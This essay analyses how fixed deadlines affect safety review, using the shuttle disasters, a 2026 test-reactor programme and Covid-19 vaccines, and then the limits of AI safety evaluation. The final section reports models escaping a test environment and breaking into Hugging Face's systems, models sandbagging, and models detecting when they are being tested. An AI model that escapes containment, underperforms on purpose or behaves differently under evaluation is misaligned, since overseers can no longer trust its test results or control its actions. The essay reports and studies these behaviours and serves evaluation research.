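After Challenger, the Rogers Commission told NASA to set a flight rate that its resources could support. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* describes how the agency reduced the number of shuttle launches it needed. NASA also created a safety office at its headquarters, but each spaceflight centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director. By late 2002 NASA was planning four launches in five months, which would have required about as much preparation as the launch schedule before Challenger did.

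The Columbia board wanted to separate technical decisions from the schedule. Gehman told the House Committee on Science that the shuttle's programme office controlled the schedule, the budget, the technical requirements and the waivers, so it could trade safety improvements for time. The board recommended giving control of the requirements and all waivers to an independent technical authority, a group of engineers with no responsibility for cost or schedule. They would still work for NASA, but not for the shuttle programme.

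An independent engineering authority would have had to approve each flight with a known foam problem, and its engineers would have gained nothing by keeping the Node 2 date. But independent engineers can still put the burden of proof on a colleague who thinks a flight is dangerous, and they can be just as used to damaged O-rings as everyone else.

NASA set up a version of the authority in 2005, giving individual engineers formal responsibility for particular technical areas. Michael Griffin, who became administrator that year, soon replaced this with a system based at the spaceflight centres, in which engineering and safety officials could take disagreements up a separate chain to headquarters. NASA's rules still include technical authorities of this kind.

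The arrangement faced a major test in June 2006, before the second flight after Columbia. NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer declined to endorse the launch because foam might still come off the tank. Griffin overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and that waiting would squeeze the remaining flights into less time before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010. The schedule was still part of the argument for flying. But Griffin had heard the objections and publicly took responsibility for rejecting them, whereas the top officials in 1986 had not known of any.

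The shuttle landed safely, as did every later flight until the programme ended in 2011. This record is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because even at the old loss rate of two in 113 flights, there was about a two-in-three chance that all 22 flights after Columbia would return safely.

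## The case for political deadlines: test reactors and Covid-19 vaccines

Commissions of inquiry usually examine deadlines that ended in disaster, but supporters of political deadlines can point to two recent American successes. In May 2025 President Trump asked for three new test reactors to start up by 4 July 2026, and four did. In 2020 his first administration wanted a Covid-19 vaccine within months, although new vaccines usually took years, and the country had two by Christmas.

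The argument for a fixed date is that without one, a reviewer can always ask for one more study. Reviewers have good reason to ask, because people will blame whoever approved a reactor that has an accident, while hardly anyone complains about a reactor that was never built. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025), Trump blamed "overregulated complacency" for the decline of Idaho National Laboratory (INL), which stopped building new reactors in the 1970s. A fixed date ends the review, forces engineers to decide which parts of a project can wait, and gives investors and officials a reason to provide money and staff now.

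Supporters also expect real test data sooner. Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors*, the fullest defence of the reactor programme, argues that American developers have too often gone straight from a paper design to a commercial plant, where every problem is expensive to fix. It cites the two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia. A team that builds a prototype learns early if a part doesn't fit or if workers can't follow the planned construction sequence. The article argues that for some developers the deadline was a "forcing function" that replaced a decade of development with a few years.

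### What the order asked for

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms in a chain reaction. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. After 100 generations, the reaction falls to 37% of its original rate if k is 0.99 and grows to 2.7 times that rate if k is 1.01. The reaction is critical when k equals 1, which means it sustains itself at a steady rate.

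That rate can be high or very low. World Nuclear News' *Valar Atomics achieves criticality in DOE Reactor Pilot Program* (2026) explains that in zero-power criticality, the reaction sustains itself, but the reactor does not reach full operating temperature and no fluid actively carries heat away.

The order required the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, to create a pilot programme "for reactor construction and operation outside the National Laboratories" and to approve at least three reactors under it, with the goal of making each one critical by 4 July 2026. The order set no penalty for missing the date, but it was the country's 250th birthday, and Wright publicly promised that several reactors would be ready. The Department of Energy chose 11 projects in August 2025. Research reactors usually take at least two years from the start of construction, according to Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's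 nuclear office until 2024.

| Reactor | Company | First critical | Site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0 | Antares | 4 June 2026 | INL |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | 18 June 2026 | San Rafael Energy Lab, Utah |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | 30 June 2026 | INL |
| Critical Test Reactor | Aalo Atomics | 4 July 2026 | INL |
| Groves | Oklo | August 2026 | Private land in Texas |

Only Ward 250 met the order's exact terms by the deadline. The other three reactors were at INL, and Unity was part of the pilot programme's successor, Nuclear Energy Launch Pad. When Unity started up, the Department of Energy (2026) announced that it had fulfilled the president's order, but omitted the words "outside the National Laboratories" from its description of the order.

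The phrase probably means off the laboratories' land, though it could conceivably mean outside their usual procedures. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Safety Policy for Offsite Nuclear Facilities* defines "offsite" by land and repeats the goal of three reactors outside the laboratories. By that definition, the department was two reactors short on 4 July and one short after Groves started up in August.

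Kincer and Houghtalen (2026), writing for the energy policy group ClearPath, concluded that the president's goal had "turned out to be conservative". This is true only of the looser version of the goal, though a reactor's location has little to do with whether its physics works.

### Reactors that make almost no heat

The companies made the deadline easier to meet by testing reactors smaller than the products they meant to sell. Mark-0 ran at less than 100 watts with no coolant, according to a department briefing by Garrish (2026), *Reactor Pilot Program Update*. Aalo had planned for Aalo-X, a 30-megawatt plant with a turbine, to reach criticality in 2026. On 4 July it instead started a zero-power reactor built to check the physics and controls of Aalo-X.

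Valar was more ambitious. In May it said it aimed to produce power by 4 July, according to POWER's *Valar Atomic’s Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* (2026). By late June its Ward 250 reactor was making tens of kilowatts of heat. Radiant kept its goal of running its reactor for 150 hours at full power and missed the 4 July date.

The department also improved its odds by choosing 11 projects when it needed three. If each project had an independent 30% chance of meeting the deadline, the chance of at least three succeeding would have been 69%, compared with less than 3% if the department had chosen only three.

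Low power greatly reduces the danger. A reactor that has run for a long time still gives off 6% or 7% of its former heat just after shutdown, because the products of fission keep decaying. That heat melted fuel at Three Mile Island and Fukushima when cooling failed. For a 30-megawatt reactor it would be about 2 megawatts, but for Mark-0 it would be at most 7 watts. (Small reactors can still kill people nearby. In 1961 three operators died at what is now INL when one of them pulled a control rod too far out of a small Army reactor that staff had shut down for maintenance.)

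For the same reason, the tests revealed little about cooling. The Department of Energy (2026) announced that Mark-0's test "confirms that the reactor can operate safely", but a test without coolant can't confirm that a version that has to get rid of a megawatt of heat would be safe. In Boise State Public Radio's *Red, white and glowing blue* (2026), Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the nuclear industry, called the race "essentially an exercise in public relations" and warned against confusing these machines with a reactor that can generate electricity safely.

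Breakthrough Journal concedes that the administration chose the date for effect. It argues that nobody sensible expected commercial plants by July, and that a zero-power test is a necessary step toward them. That is a good answer to the complaint about publicity, but it doesn't address Lyman's other complaint, about the rules.

### A faster review with fewer rules

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency, normally licenses commercial reactors. For the pilot programme, the Department of Energy reviewed the designs and the NRC only advised. The department's *Authorization Pathway for Nuclear Facilities* (2025) sets out the stages of authorization.

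The company and the department first sign a contract and agree which safety requirements apply. The company submits a preliminary safety analysis when the design is about half complete, and a final one once the reactor is largely built. A department team then carries out a readiness review of the equipment, procedures and staff training, and the Secretary of Energy decides whether a new reactor may start. Operators begin with the least hazardous tests and need approval to pass certain hold points.

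Reviewers have at most 45 days to approve each safety document or return significant comments, so they can meet the deadline by objecting. The Fourth of July date also put pressure on the outcome. It appears in the department's offsite safety policy one sentence after the commitment to adequate protection of workers and the public. The policy also gives applicants a "Concierge Team" whose members report directly to the secretary. So Wright had promised the reactors, oversaw the team helping companies through the process, and signed the startup approvals.

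The department also rewrote its safety rules and showed them to the companies but not to the public, as Brumfiel (2026) reported in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*. Officials cut more than 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total, and reduced seven security directives, over 500 pages long, to one of 23 pages. Companies no longer had to keep radiation doses as far below the legal limit as was reasonably achievable, or make a specific engineer responsible for understanding each critical safety system. The new rules say that radioactive discharges into public sewers "should be avoided", where the old ones prohibited them with a few exceptions. The department released the rules a month later, according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026).

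The Department of Energy's *5 Fast Facts about DOE Reactor Authorization* (2026) replies that the department removed repetition and needless detail, such as fitness tests for security guards, and kept the safety standards themselves. Some of the cuts may well be harmless, and Huff agreed that the rule on minimising doses was worth reconsidering. But she called the revision "very clearly a loosening", and changing "prohibited" to "should be avoided" does more than remove repetition. Christopher Hanson, a former NRC chairman whom Trump dismissed, doubted that the cuts would save much time, because companies would be less sure how to comply.

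### How much the date achieved

The reviews did end, and Deployable Energy had approval for its preliminary safety analysis 106 days after it began the project, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). But the department introduced the date together with shorter rules and 45-day reviews, so the effect of the date alone is unclear. Congress similarly introduced drug-review deadlines together with money for reviewers. A time limit on each review could also have stopped reviewers from asking for studies indefinitely, without a promise that three reactors would pass.

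The claim about scope is stronger. Without a deadline, Aalo might have spent another year on its full plant before testing a core. Building the small reactor first was probably cheaper and safer. But officials under the same deadline were also reducing the scope of the safety rules.

The claim that a deadline brings in money and staff has less support. In June 2025 a senior official told the companies, "This is not a funding opportunity," and they had to rely mainly on private investors. Around 30 department experts and a dozen on loan from the NRC were reviewing 11 designs, or about four people per design. NPR (2025) reported that the department's nuclear office had also asked universities for volunteers to help speed up safety reviews. If anything, the deadline created a need for reviewers faster than the department could find them.

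Test data did arrive sooner, and it may prove valuable. In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies use results from these programmes in applications for commercial licences. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that companies must explain how the commercial plant differs from the test reactor, and that the NRC still makes its own assessment. That assessment protects against a hurried earlier review, provided the NRC's staff have time to check the evidence behind the results.

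None of the four startups led to a reported accident, but this is weak evidence that the reviews were good enough. Even if each startup had a 10% chance of a serious accident, there would be a 66% chance that none of the four had one. The tests were also so small that they probably wouldn't have damaged even a badly reviewed reactor. Longer runs at higher power will be more informative, and Oklo has permission to begin them at Groves. World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026) reported that the department cleared the reactor's last hold point in November.

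### A vaccine before the election

The government could not make the final release of a vaccine small and harmless, because it planned to vaccinate most of the population. Operation Warp Speed, the federal vaccine programme, aimed to have the first doses available by January 2021. However, President Trump often said that a vaccine could be on the market before the election on 3 November 2020 (Medical Xpress, *US agency wants 2 months safety data before approving COVID-19 vaccine*, 2020).

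A vaccine needed the FDA's emergency use authorization, which permits a product during an emergency on less evidence than full approval requires. In guidance published on 6 October, the agency asked for a median of at least two months of follow-up after the last dose, meaning at least half of the participants had to be followed for that long. The FDA also wanted at least five severe cases of Covid-19 in the placebo group, according to GBH's *FDA releases long-awaited COVID-19 vaccine guidance* (2020).

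Pfizer's trial schedule made it almost impossible to meet the two-month condition by the election on 3 November. The large trial began in late July and gave two doses three weeks apart. For half the participants to be two months past their second dose by the election, they would have needed their first by about 13 August. Pfizer estimated that it did not reach 30,000 participants until the third week of September, Roll Call reported, and by then it was expanding the trial to 44,000.

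Two months of follow-up is a compromise. Side effects that a vaccine plausibly causes usually begin within about six weeks, and doctors need some time to assess them. Sheldon Toubman, the consumer representative on the FDA's advisory committee, asked, "Isn't two months a little short?" and pointed out that the World Health Organization recommended three. But committee members broadly agreed that the FDA should not accept less than the standard in its guidance, according to the FDA (2020).

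### How the condition survived

PharmTech (2020) reported that opposition within the administration delayed the guidance by several weeks. Two officials told GBH that nobody had blocked it and that it had simply gone through review. On the morning of 6 October, the FDA made some of its advice to vaccine makers public by including it in briefing papers for the advisory committee. The formal guidance followed within hours, according to RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020).

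FDA guidance is not legally binding, and the president could have replaced the agency's commissioner. The condition still held because breaking it would have been public and damaging. Nine vaccine makers had pledged in September not to apply until they met the FDA's standards. They had a commercial reason, since a vaccine is of little use if people refuse it. In *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, Krause and Gruber (2020), then senior vaccine officials at the FDA, likewise tied public confidence to the rigour of the criteria.

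Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine appeared to be more than 90% effective, and applied for authorization on 20 November, once it had the two months of data. The advisory committee endorsed the vaccine on 10 December. The next day, The Washington Post reported that the White House chief of staff, Mark Meadows, had told the FDA commissioner, Stephen Hahn, to authorize it by the end of the day or resign. Hahn disputed that account. The FDA authorized the vaccine that evening, and Moderna's a week later. If the report was right, this was an executive-set deadline with a severe penalty. But it came after the trial, the follow-up and the committee's vote, so it can't have saved more than a day or so.

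Covid-19 was killing about 2,500 Americans a day in December, and an earlier authorization might have saved some of them. But supplies were short, and states were slow to give out the doses they had. Fewer than 3 million people had received a first dose by the end of the year, while officials had hoped for 20 million.

Two months of follow-up did not reveal every side effect, either. If none of 20,000 vaccinated people has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 6,700, using the usual 95% confidence limit. A rare clotting disorder linked to Johnson & Johnson's vaccine came to light in April 2021, after six reported cases in nearly 7 million doses. A trial with 20,000 vaccinated people would almost certainly have missed it, even with a few more months of follow-up.

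### Taking the risk with money

Warp Speed saved most of its time by overlapping steps that normally happen in sequence. A company normally waits for the results of a large trial before it pays for mass production, because most of that money is lost if the vaccine fails. In 2020 companies made doses while the trials were still running, and the government carried much of the financial risk through development funding and advance orders worth more than $10 billion. Companies also began their large trials soon after the first results on dosing and short-term safety, while still monitoring the earlier volunteers.

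The government backed six vaccines that used three different technologies, expecting some to fail. Sanofi's fell behind after producing a weak immune response in older people, and AstraZeneca's was never authorized in the United States. In early 2021 a contractor's factory in Baltimore contaminated enough Johnson & Johnson vaccine for up to 15 million doses. The mistake wasted money and time, but Johnson & Johnson caught the contaminated batch in its own quality checks before any of it reached patients.

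This is concurrency, as with the missile interceptors that the Pentagon installed before they had hit a target in a test. But the Pentagon put its interceptors into service, whereas the vaccine doses stayed in storage until the trials were over.

The deadline was only one reason the Covid-19 vaccines were developed so quickly. Researchers had already worked on messenger RNA and related coronaviruses for years, and the epidemic was so widespread that the trials quickly recorded enough infections to compare the vaccinated and control groups. A new vaccine for a rare disease would have taken much longer with the same funding.

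### When a date seems to do little harm

Five conditions help to explain why neither date did visible harm, though each case met only some of them.

| Condition | Test reactors | Covid-19 vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| A completion test that anyone can check | Yes for criticality, but officials relaxed the rule on location | Yes: infections in two groups and a stated length of follow-up |
| Small consequences of failure | Yes, at almost no power | Only for production before authorization |
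| Extra resources | Private money, but few reviewers | Yes, billions of dollars |
| Freedom to shrink the goal | Yes | Partly: fewer doses, with priority groups first |
| A gate the date cannot move | Doubtful | Yes, in practice |

A clear completion test makes it hard to announce success early, but the test may not measure safety. Instruments can show that a reactor is critical, but a critical reactor can still be dangerous. Extra money also has limits. It paid for vaccine factories to start early but couldn't shorten the two months of follow-up.

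The last condition matters most when failure could hurt many people. Vaccine makers could hurry wherever a mistake would only waste money, because no doses could reach the public until the FDA's condition was met. The reactor programme had a weaker check, since the official who had promised the result also gave the final approval, under rules the department had rewritten to speed things up. That check was enough partly because the first tests were so small.

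The department did hold some projects back. According to *The Race to Criticality* (genathekernel, 2026), Oklo's Groves reactor had approval for its safety analysis but in early July was still waiting for permission to start, and it missed the deadline. By then the department had the three reactors it was counting toward the president's goal, so making Oklo wait had little downside for the department. It never had to decide whether to hold back a reactor it needed to meet the deadline.

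## What a safety evaluation of an AI model can establish in a fixed time

A physicist with a neutron detector can confirm that a reactor is critical. No instrument can confirm that an AI model is safe. That difference supports an argument that deadlines do more damage in AI than elsewhere:

1. People put more effort into work that others can check and reward, and they take some of it from work that others can't check.
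2. Anyone can check exactly whether a company kept a date.
3. Outsiders can check only weakly whether an AI model is safe, and the company that made it can't do much better.
4. A deadline therefore draws more effort away from safety in AI than in fields with firmer tests.

The conclusion also assumes that the deadlines are equally strict and that safety work competes with other work for people's time.

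### The multitask model

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out the reasoning behind the first premise. In their model, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks but can base pay only on an imperfect measure of each. The worker weighs the pay for each task against the strain of doing it.

In a simple version, a team puts effort a into finishing by the date and effort s into safety testing. The strain of the work is ½(a² + s² + as), where the last term makes each task more tiring as the team does more of the other. The company rewards the team with A per unit of a and S per unit of s. The team's reward minus its strain is greatest when a + s/2 = A and s + a/2 = S.

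If the rewards for meeting the date and for testing are both 1, the team puts 2/3 of a unit of effort into each task. If the company raises the reward for meeting the date to 1.5 and leaves the reward for testing at 1, effort on the date doubles to 4/3 and effort on testing halves to 1/3. Testing stops when the reward for meeting the date reaches 2.

The company could raise S as well, but a noisy measure of safety would make much of that reward depend on luck. Workers want extra pay for taking that risk, so rewarding a badly measured task is expensive. Holmström and Milgrom showed that if an employer can't measure an essential task at all, the best contract may be a fixed wage, with no reward for the measurable task either. In teaching, for example, they noted that bonuses for test scores could lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. For a product launch, this suggests a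 mild penalty for lateness when nobody can measure safety well.

People who test AI models usually care whether the models are safe, and many took the job for that reason. The variable S can include such motives, like pride in the work or fear of causing harm. These motives raise the effort testers put into testing, but a stricter date still shifts effort away from it.

A better objection is that the two tasks may help each other. If finding faults early saves time later, the last term in the strain becomes negative and a stricter date leads to more testing. This is plausible for faults that stop a product from working, but less so for behaviour that no customer will notice for months. Consistent with the first premise, patent examiners cut back on laborious searches when they had fewer hours, and the software students in the shortcut experiments often met impossible deadlines by cheating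 in ways their managers couldn't see.

### Criticality and the automated intern

The second premise is true of dates, but a vague goal can make it hard to tell whether someone has met a deadline. Everyone agreed on what criticality meant for the test reactors, yet officials still dropped the awkward wording about location. Research milestones leave much more room for interpretation.

In October 2025 Altman said on a livestream that OpenAI considered it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. He announced no penalty for missing either date, so they look more like targets than deadlines, although he called the goals the "core thrust" of OpenAI's research programme.

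OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) on 6 September 2026 that "according to our measurements" it had reached the first goal, an AI "research intern". It meant a system that can do clearly specified research work while people direct it, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Later that month Altman told developers, "We now have an AI research intern" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*).

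That definition gives no success rate and no limit on how much direction the system may need. OpenAI published data with the announcement showing that its researchers were getting 3.1 working days of effort from AI agents for every eight hours of human labour, but rarely used agents for high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, more than half of the successful runs had needed at least one human intervention, according to irtafax's Ukrainian report on the same data, *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*.

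In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report estimated that agents working on their own completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Work that appeared finished could still need substantial correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

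None of this contradicts the September announcement, since human interns need help too and the definition requires only that the system can do some of the longer tasks. But it is hard to think of a plausible result that would have forced OpenAI to announce that it had missed the goal, the way measuring k at 0.98 would have forced a physicist to admit that the reactor was not critical.

A loosely defined goal may be good for safety. OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning that summer, after its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It still announced the intern in the month Altman had named. If the goal had been a fixed score, the pause might have made OpenAI miss the date, and its leaders would have had more reason to resist pausing.

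A product launch is less flexible than a research goal, because customers either can or can't use the model on the day. The second premise therefore applies well to releases but poorly to research goals. OpenAI describes the system due in March 2028 as a researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision, and its leaders will have considerable say in whether a system meets that description. They are less sure what would make it safe. According to Help Net Security, the company has admitted that it does not know how to safely achieve full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.

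### Thirty thousand clean trials

Safety tests do find problems. OpenAI, for example, held back GPT-6.1 Astra after deciding that it did not stay well enough within what users had authorised. But while tests can prove that a model behaves dangerously, finding no dangerous behaviour shows only that it is probably rare in the conditions tested.

If every trial is independent and has the same chance p of failure, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which is the highest failure rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials with no failures.

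A behaviour that occurs once in a million uses has about a 3% chance of appearing in 30,000 trials. If people use the model 100 million times a day, the behaviour will occur about 100 times a day. Testers would need three million trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

If a single failure turns up in 30,000 trials, the upper limit on the estimated failure rate rises to about 1 in 6,300. Engineers can retrain the model to remove the fault, but the 30,000 trials then apply to a version that the company no longer plans to release.

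Trials of AI models are rarely independent. Testers may write 300 scenarios and run each one 100 times, for 30,000 runs in total. If every run of a scenario ends the same way, they have only 300 independent trials and cannot rule out failure rates below 1 in 100. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.5, a standard correction from survey statistics divides 30,000 by 1 + 99 × 0.5, or 50.5. The testers then have the equivalent of about 590 independent trials and cannot rule out failure rates below about 1 in 200.

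The trials may not resemble real use either. Suppose 1% of uses are long jobs in which the model has access to someone's email, and it does something harmful in one of every 1,000 such jobs. At 100 million uses a day, the model would cause harm 1,000 times a day. A test made up only of short conversations would not find this, even if it were repeated many times.

METR has acknowledged that its test tasks differ from real work, and Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes some of the differences. In these tasks, a computer can score every answer, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom scarce and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. The tasks measure ability, but a safety test with the same features would leave out many of the situations in which an agent might do damage. Attackers make the problem worse because they look for inputs that cause failures, so a company can learn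 little from an average failure rate about how often attacks will succeed.

Engineers use a theory of loads and materials to show that a bridge is safe, rather than driving 30,000 lorries over it. An AI company could likewise argue from a system's design instead of counting trials, for example by showing that a model has no route to the internet or is too weak to do serious harm. This is the best objection to the third premise, and it is partly right. Engineers can inspect and attack a sealed environment separately from the model inside it. An argument from weakness is also convincing when a model can't do tasks much easier than the dangerous one.

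The Hugging Face break-in showed that models can escape an environment that engineers thought would contain them. Nobody has a theory that predicts a model's behaviour from its parameters the way physics predicts a reactor's decay heat. An argument that a model is safe because it is too weak to do harm is only as reliable as the testers' knowledge of what it can do.

### Finding out what a model can do

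A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the tester gave it poor instructions, too few tools or too little computing power. Repeating the same test doesn't show which of these caused the failure.

Testers have to work to draw out a model's abilities, a process researchers call elicitation. With gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained the model for harmful tasks to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make it. For GPT-5, it gave some outside testers versions with fewer safeguards and asked biology experts to try their own scenarios on a version trained to answer any request. These methods make the estimate more realistic, but somebody with a better method could always get more out of the model, so a low score is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

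A model might also do badly on purpose when it detects a test, which is known as sandbagging. METR looked for this in GPT-5 before its release, using another AI system to review the model's reasoning, and concluded that strategic underperformance was unlikely. METR's confidence also rested partly on OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist", according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Asking was sensible because the developer knows things about the training that an outside tester can't discover, but the independent conclusion then depended partly on the developer's word.

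Models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from both tests and real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. In February 2026, the second International AI Safety Report, by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. It warned that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

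A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. To find out whether its behaviour changes, testers have to compare what it does when it recognises a test with what it does when it doesn't. They can make the test more realistic, but a more capable model may detect smaller clues.

Testers also often start on an early checkpoint, which may perform differently from the released model. OpenAI let the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, test a preview of its o3 model in December 2024. The preview scored about 76% at the cheaper of two settings. The o3 that OpenAI released the following April scored 53% at its medium setting. OpenAI had adapted the released version for its products, and the runs used different amounts of computing power, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. A lower score is reassuring if the worry is a dangerous ability, but further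 training could just as easily raise a score. A team can rerun an automated test on the final version in a few days or less, but it probably won't get its outside experts back for a second round if the release is that week.

### Tests that models have outgrown

Some safety decisions depend on how capable a model is, because companies promise stronger safeguards above a certain level of capability. METR's best-known measure of capability is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Researchers give the model tasks of many lengths and fit a curve to its success rate. They need some tasks the model can't do, because if it solves nearly everything, the 50% point lies beyond their longest tasks and they can't put an upper limit on it (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

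Models reached that range during 2026. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that even its newly enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't perform. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. If a safety policy had required stronger safeguards above 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model needed them. By May, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached roughly 16 hours, the upper edge of the measurable range, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!).

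METR then added harder tasks and published new results on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". It reports that public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, models would take about seven months to catch up with a set of tasks that extends to four times the current horizon.

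Work that requires judgement is even harder to measure, because no computer can score the answers. In one of METR's tests, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR staff who marked them considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newer models such as Opus 5.5 were, in METR's words, "borderline above the bar", though, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

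METR's measurements show the speed of AI progress much more reliably than the ability of a particular model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in those human times could shift a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That uncertainty is a bigger problem for a company deciding whether to release a model than for a forecaster, because the company needs that particular model's horizon.

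Equal proportional increases in time horizon are not equally hard for models either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase.

Benchmarks can also overstate what models do in ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates with data from inside two AI companies. Agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and about nine minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A year earlier, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl of the International AI Safety Report had described one reason in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report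 can track*: developers sometimes tune models to benchmarks in ways that don't carry over smoothly to real applications.

A benchmark can overstate how useful a model is to an office worker and still understate what a determined attacker could do with it. A safety reviewer can't assume the two errors cancel out.

### What outsiders are allowed to see

Some of the missing evidence exists but is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, to keep it from helping other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was redacted, but readers have to trust METR on the rest. Even the full evidence might not have settled the matter, since both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how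 to interpret much of it.

OpenAI likewise reviews and approves what its outside testers publish about unreleased models. It says the review is meant to check for confidential information and factual errors, and it pays the testers regardless of what they find. There are good commercial and security reasons for such rules, but they mean that outsiders usually can't tell whether a company's testers ran out of time unless the company or the testers disclose it.

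### Which work more computing can speed up

Automated tests can run in parallel. If each trial takes ten minutes, 30,000 trials take 5,000 hours on one copy of a model and five hours on 1,000 copies. Three million trials would take about three weeks on 1,000 copies, or two days on 10,000. A company with enough chips can therefore run many trials shortly before a deadline, but running more copies does not shorten a trial that lasts a day.

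Other work depends on people. Suppose a safety review consists of 20 days of automated tests followed by 20 days of expert work. Ten times the computing power would cut the total from 40 days to 22, but no amount could bring it below 20. If the chief executive wants the model released in ten days, the experts will lose at least half their time.

METR's assessment of Anthropic took four researchers 11 weeks, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Eight people might have finished sooner, but probably not in half the time, since they would all have needed to speak to many of the same busy employees. Red teamers can divide up the subjects, but each still needs time to learn how the model behaves and investigate anything odd.

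Studies of people using AI are slower still. From June to August 2025, the research group Active Site ran a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted biology tasks like those needed to make a virus. Some could use AI models and the others had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the others completed the core tasks, or four or five people in each group. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few people finishing, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. More computing power would not have sped up the lab work, which depended on growing cells. By the time Active Site published the results in February 2026, companies had released newer models.

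Researchers are also finding human studies harder to run, as METR reported of its work with software developers (*February 2026 progress report*, 2026). One reason is that a fair comparison requires some developers to work without AI, and many no longer want to.

The time needed to analyse surprises is the hardest to plan because nobody knows in advance how many there will be. If a model deletes a file it was supposed to protect, somebody has to read the record of what it did and work out whether it misunderstood the instruction, exploited a flaw in the test or ignored the rule. Testing each explanation requires a different experiment. A team that finds a surprise on the last day can either postpone the release or release the model without explaining what happened.

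AI may take over more of this work. OpenAI's agents succeed on 58% of its researchers' analytical assignments, TechRadar reported, and AI systems can read far more transcripts than people can. If they also become good at designing evaluations, more chips will speed up a larger share of a safety review. For now, people still have to check their conclusions, particularly when the reviewing model is closely related to the one being tested and may share its faults.

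### Two objections to the conclusion

Safety is also hard to check in other fields. Vaccine trials miss rare side effects, and in January 1986 NASA had only 24 shuttle flights to learn from. But a vaccine doesn't act differently because it is in a trial, and people receive the same formula that researchers tested. The argument that deadlines displace more safety work in AI than in other industries is therefore convincing when AI is compared with vaccines. It is much less so for the shuttle, which NASA could not realistically have flown 30,000 times as a test. Nobody has measured this displacement across industries, so the argument suggests the direction of the difference but not its size. An AI company can also change or withdraw a model after release, which may make up for some weak testing.

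The other objection is that safety tests reveal so little that losing some of them can't matter much. This is largely correct for repeated automated trials. Cutting 30,000 trials to 15,000 raises the lowest failure rate that testers can rule out from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. It also lowers the chance of seeing a one-in-a-million behaviour from 3% to 1.5%, but neither test would have given much protection against that behaviour.

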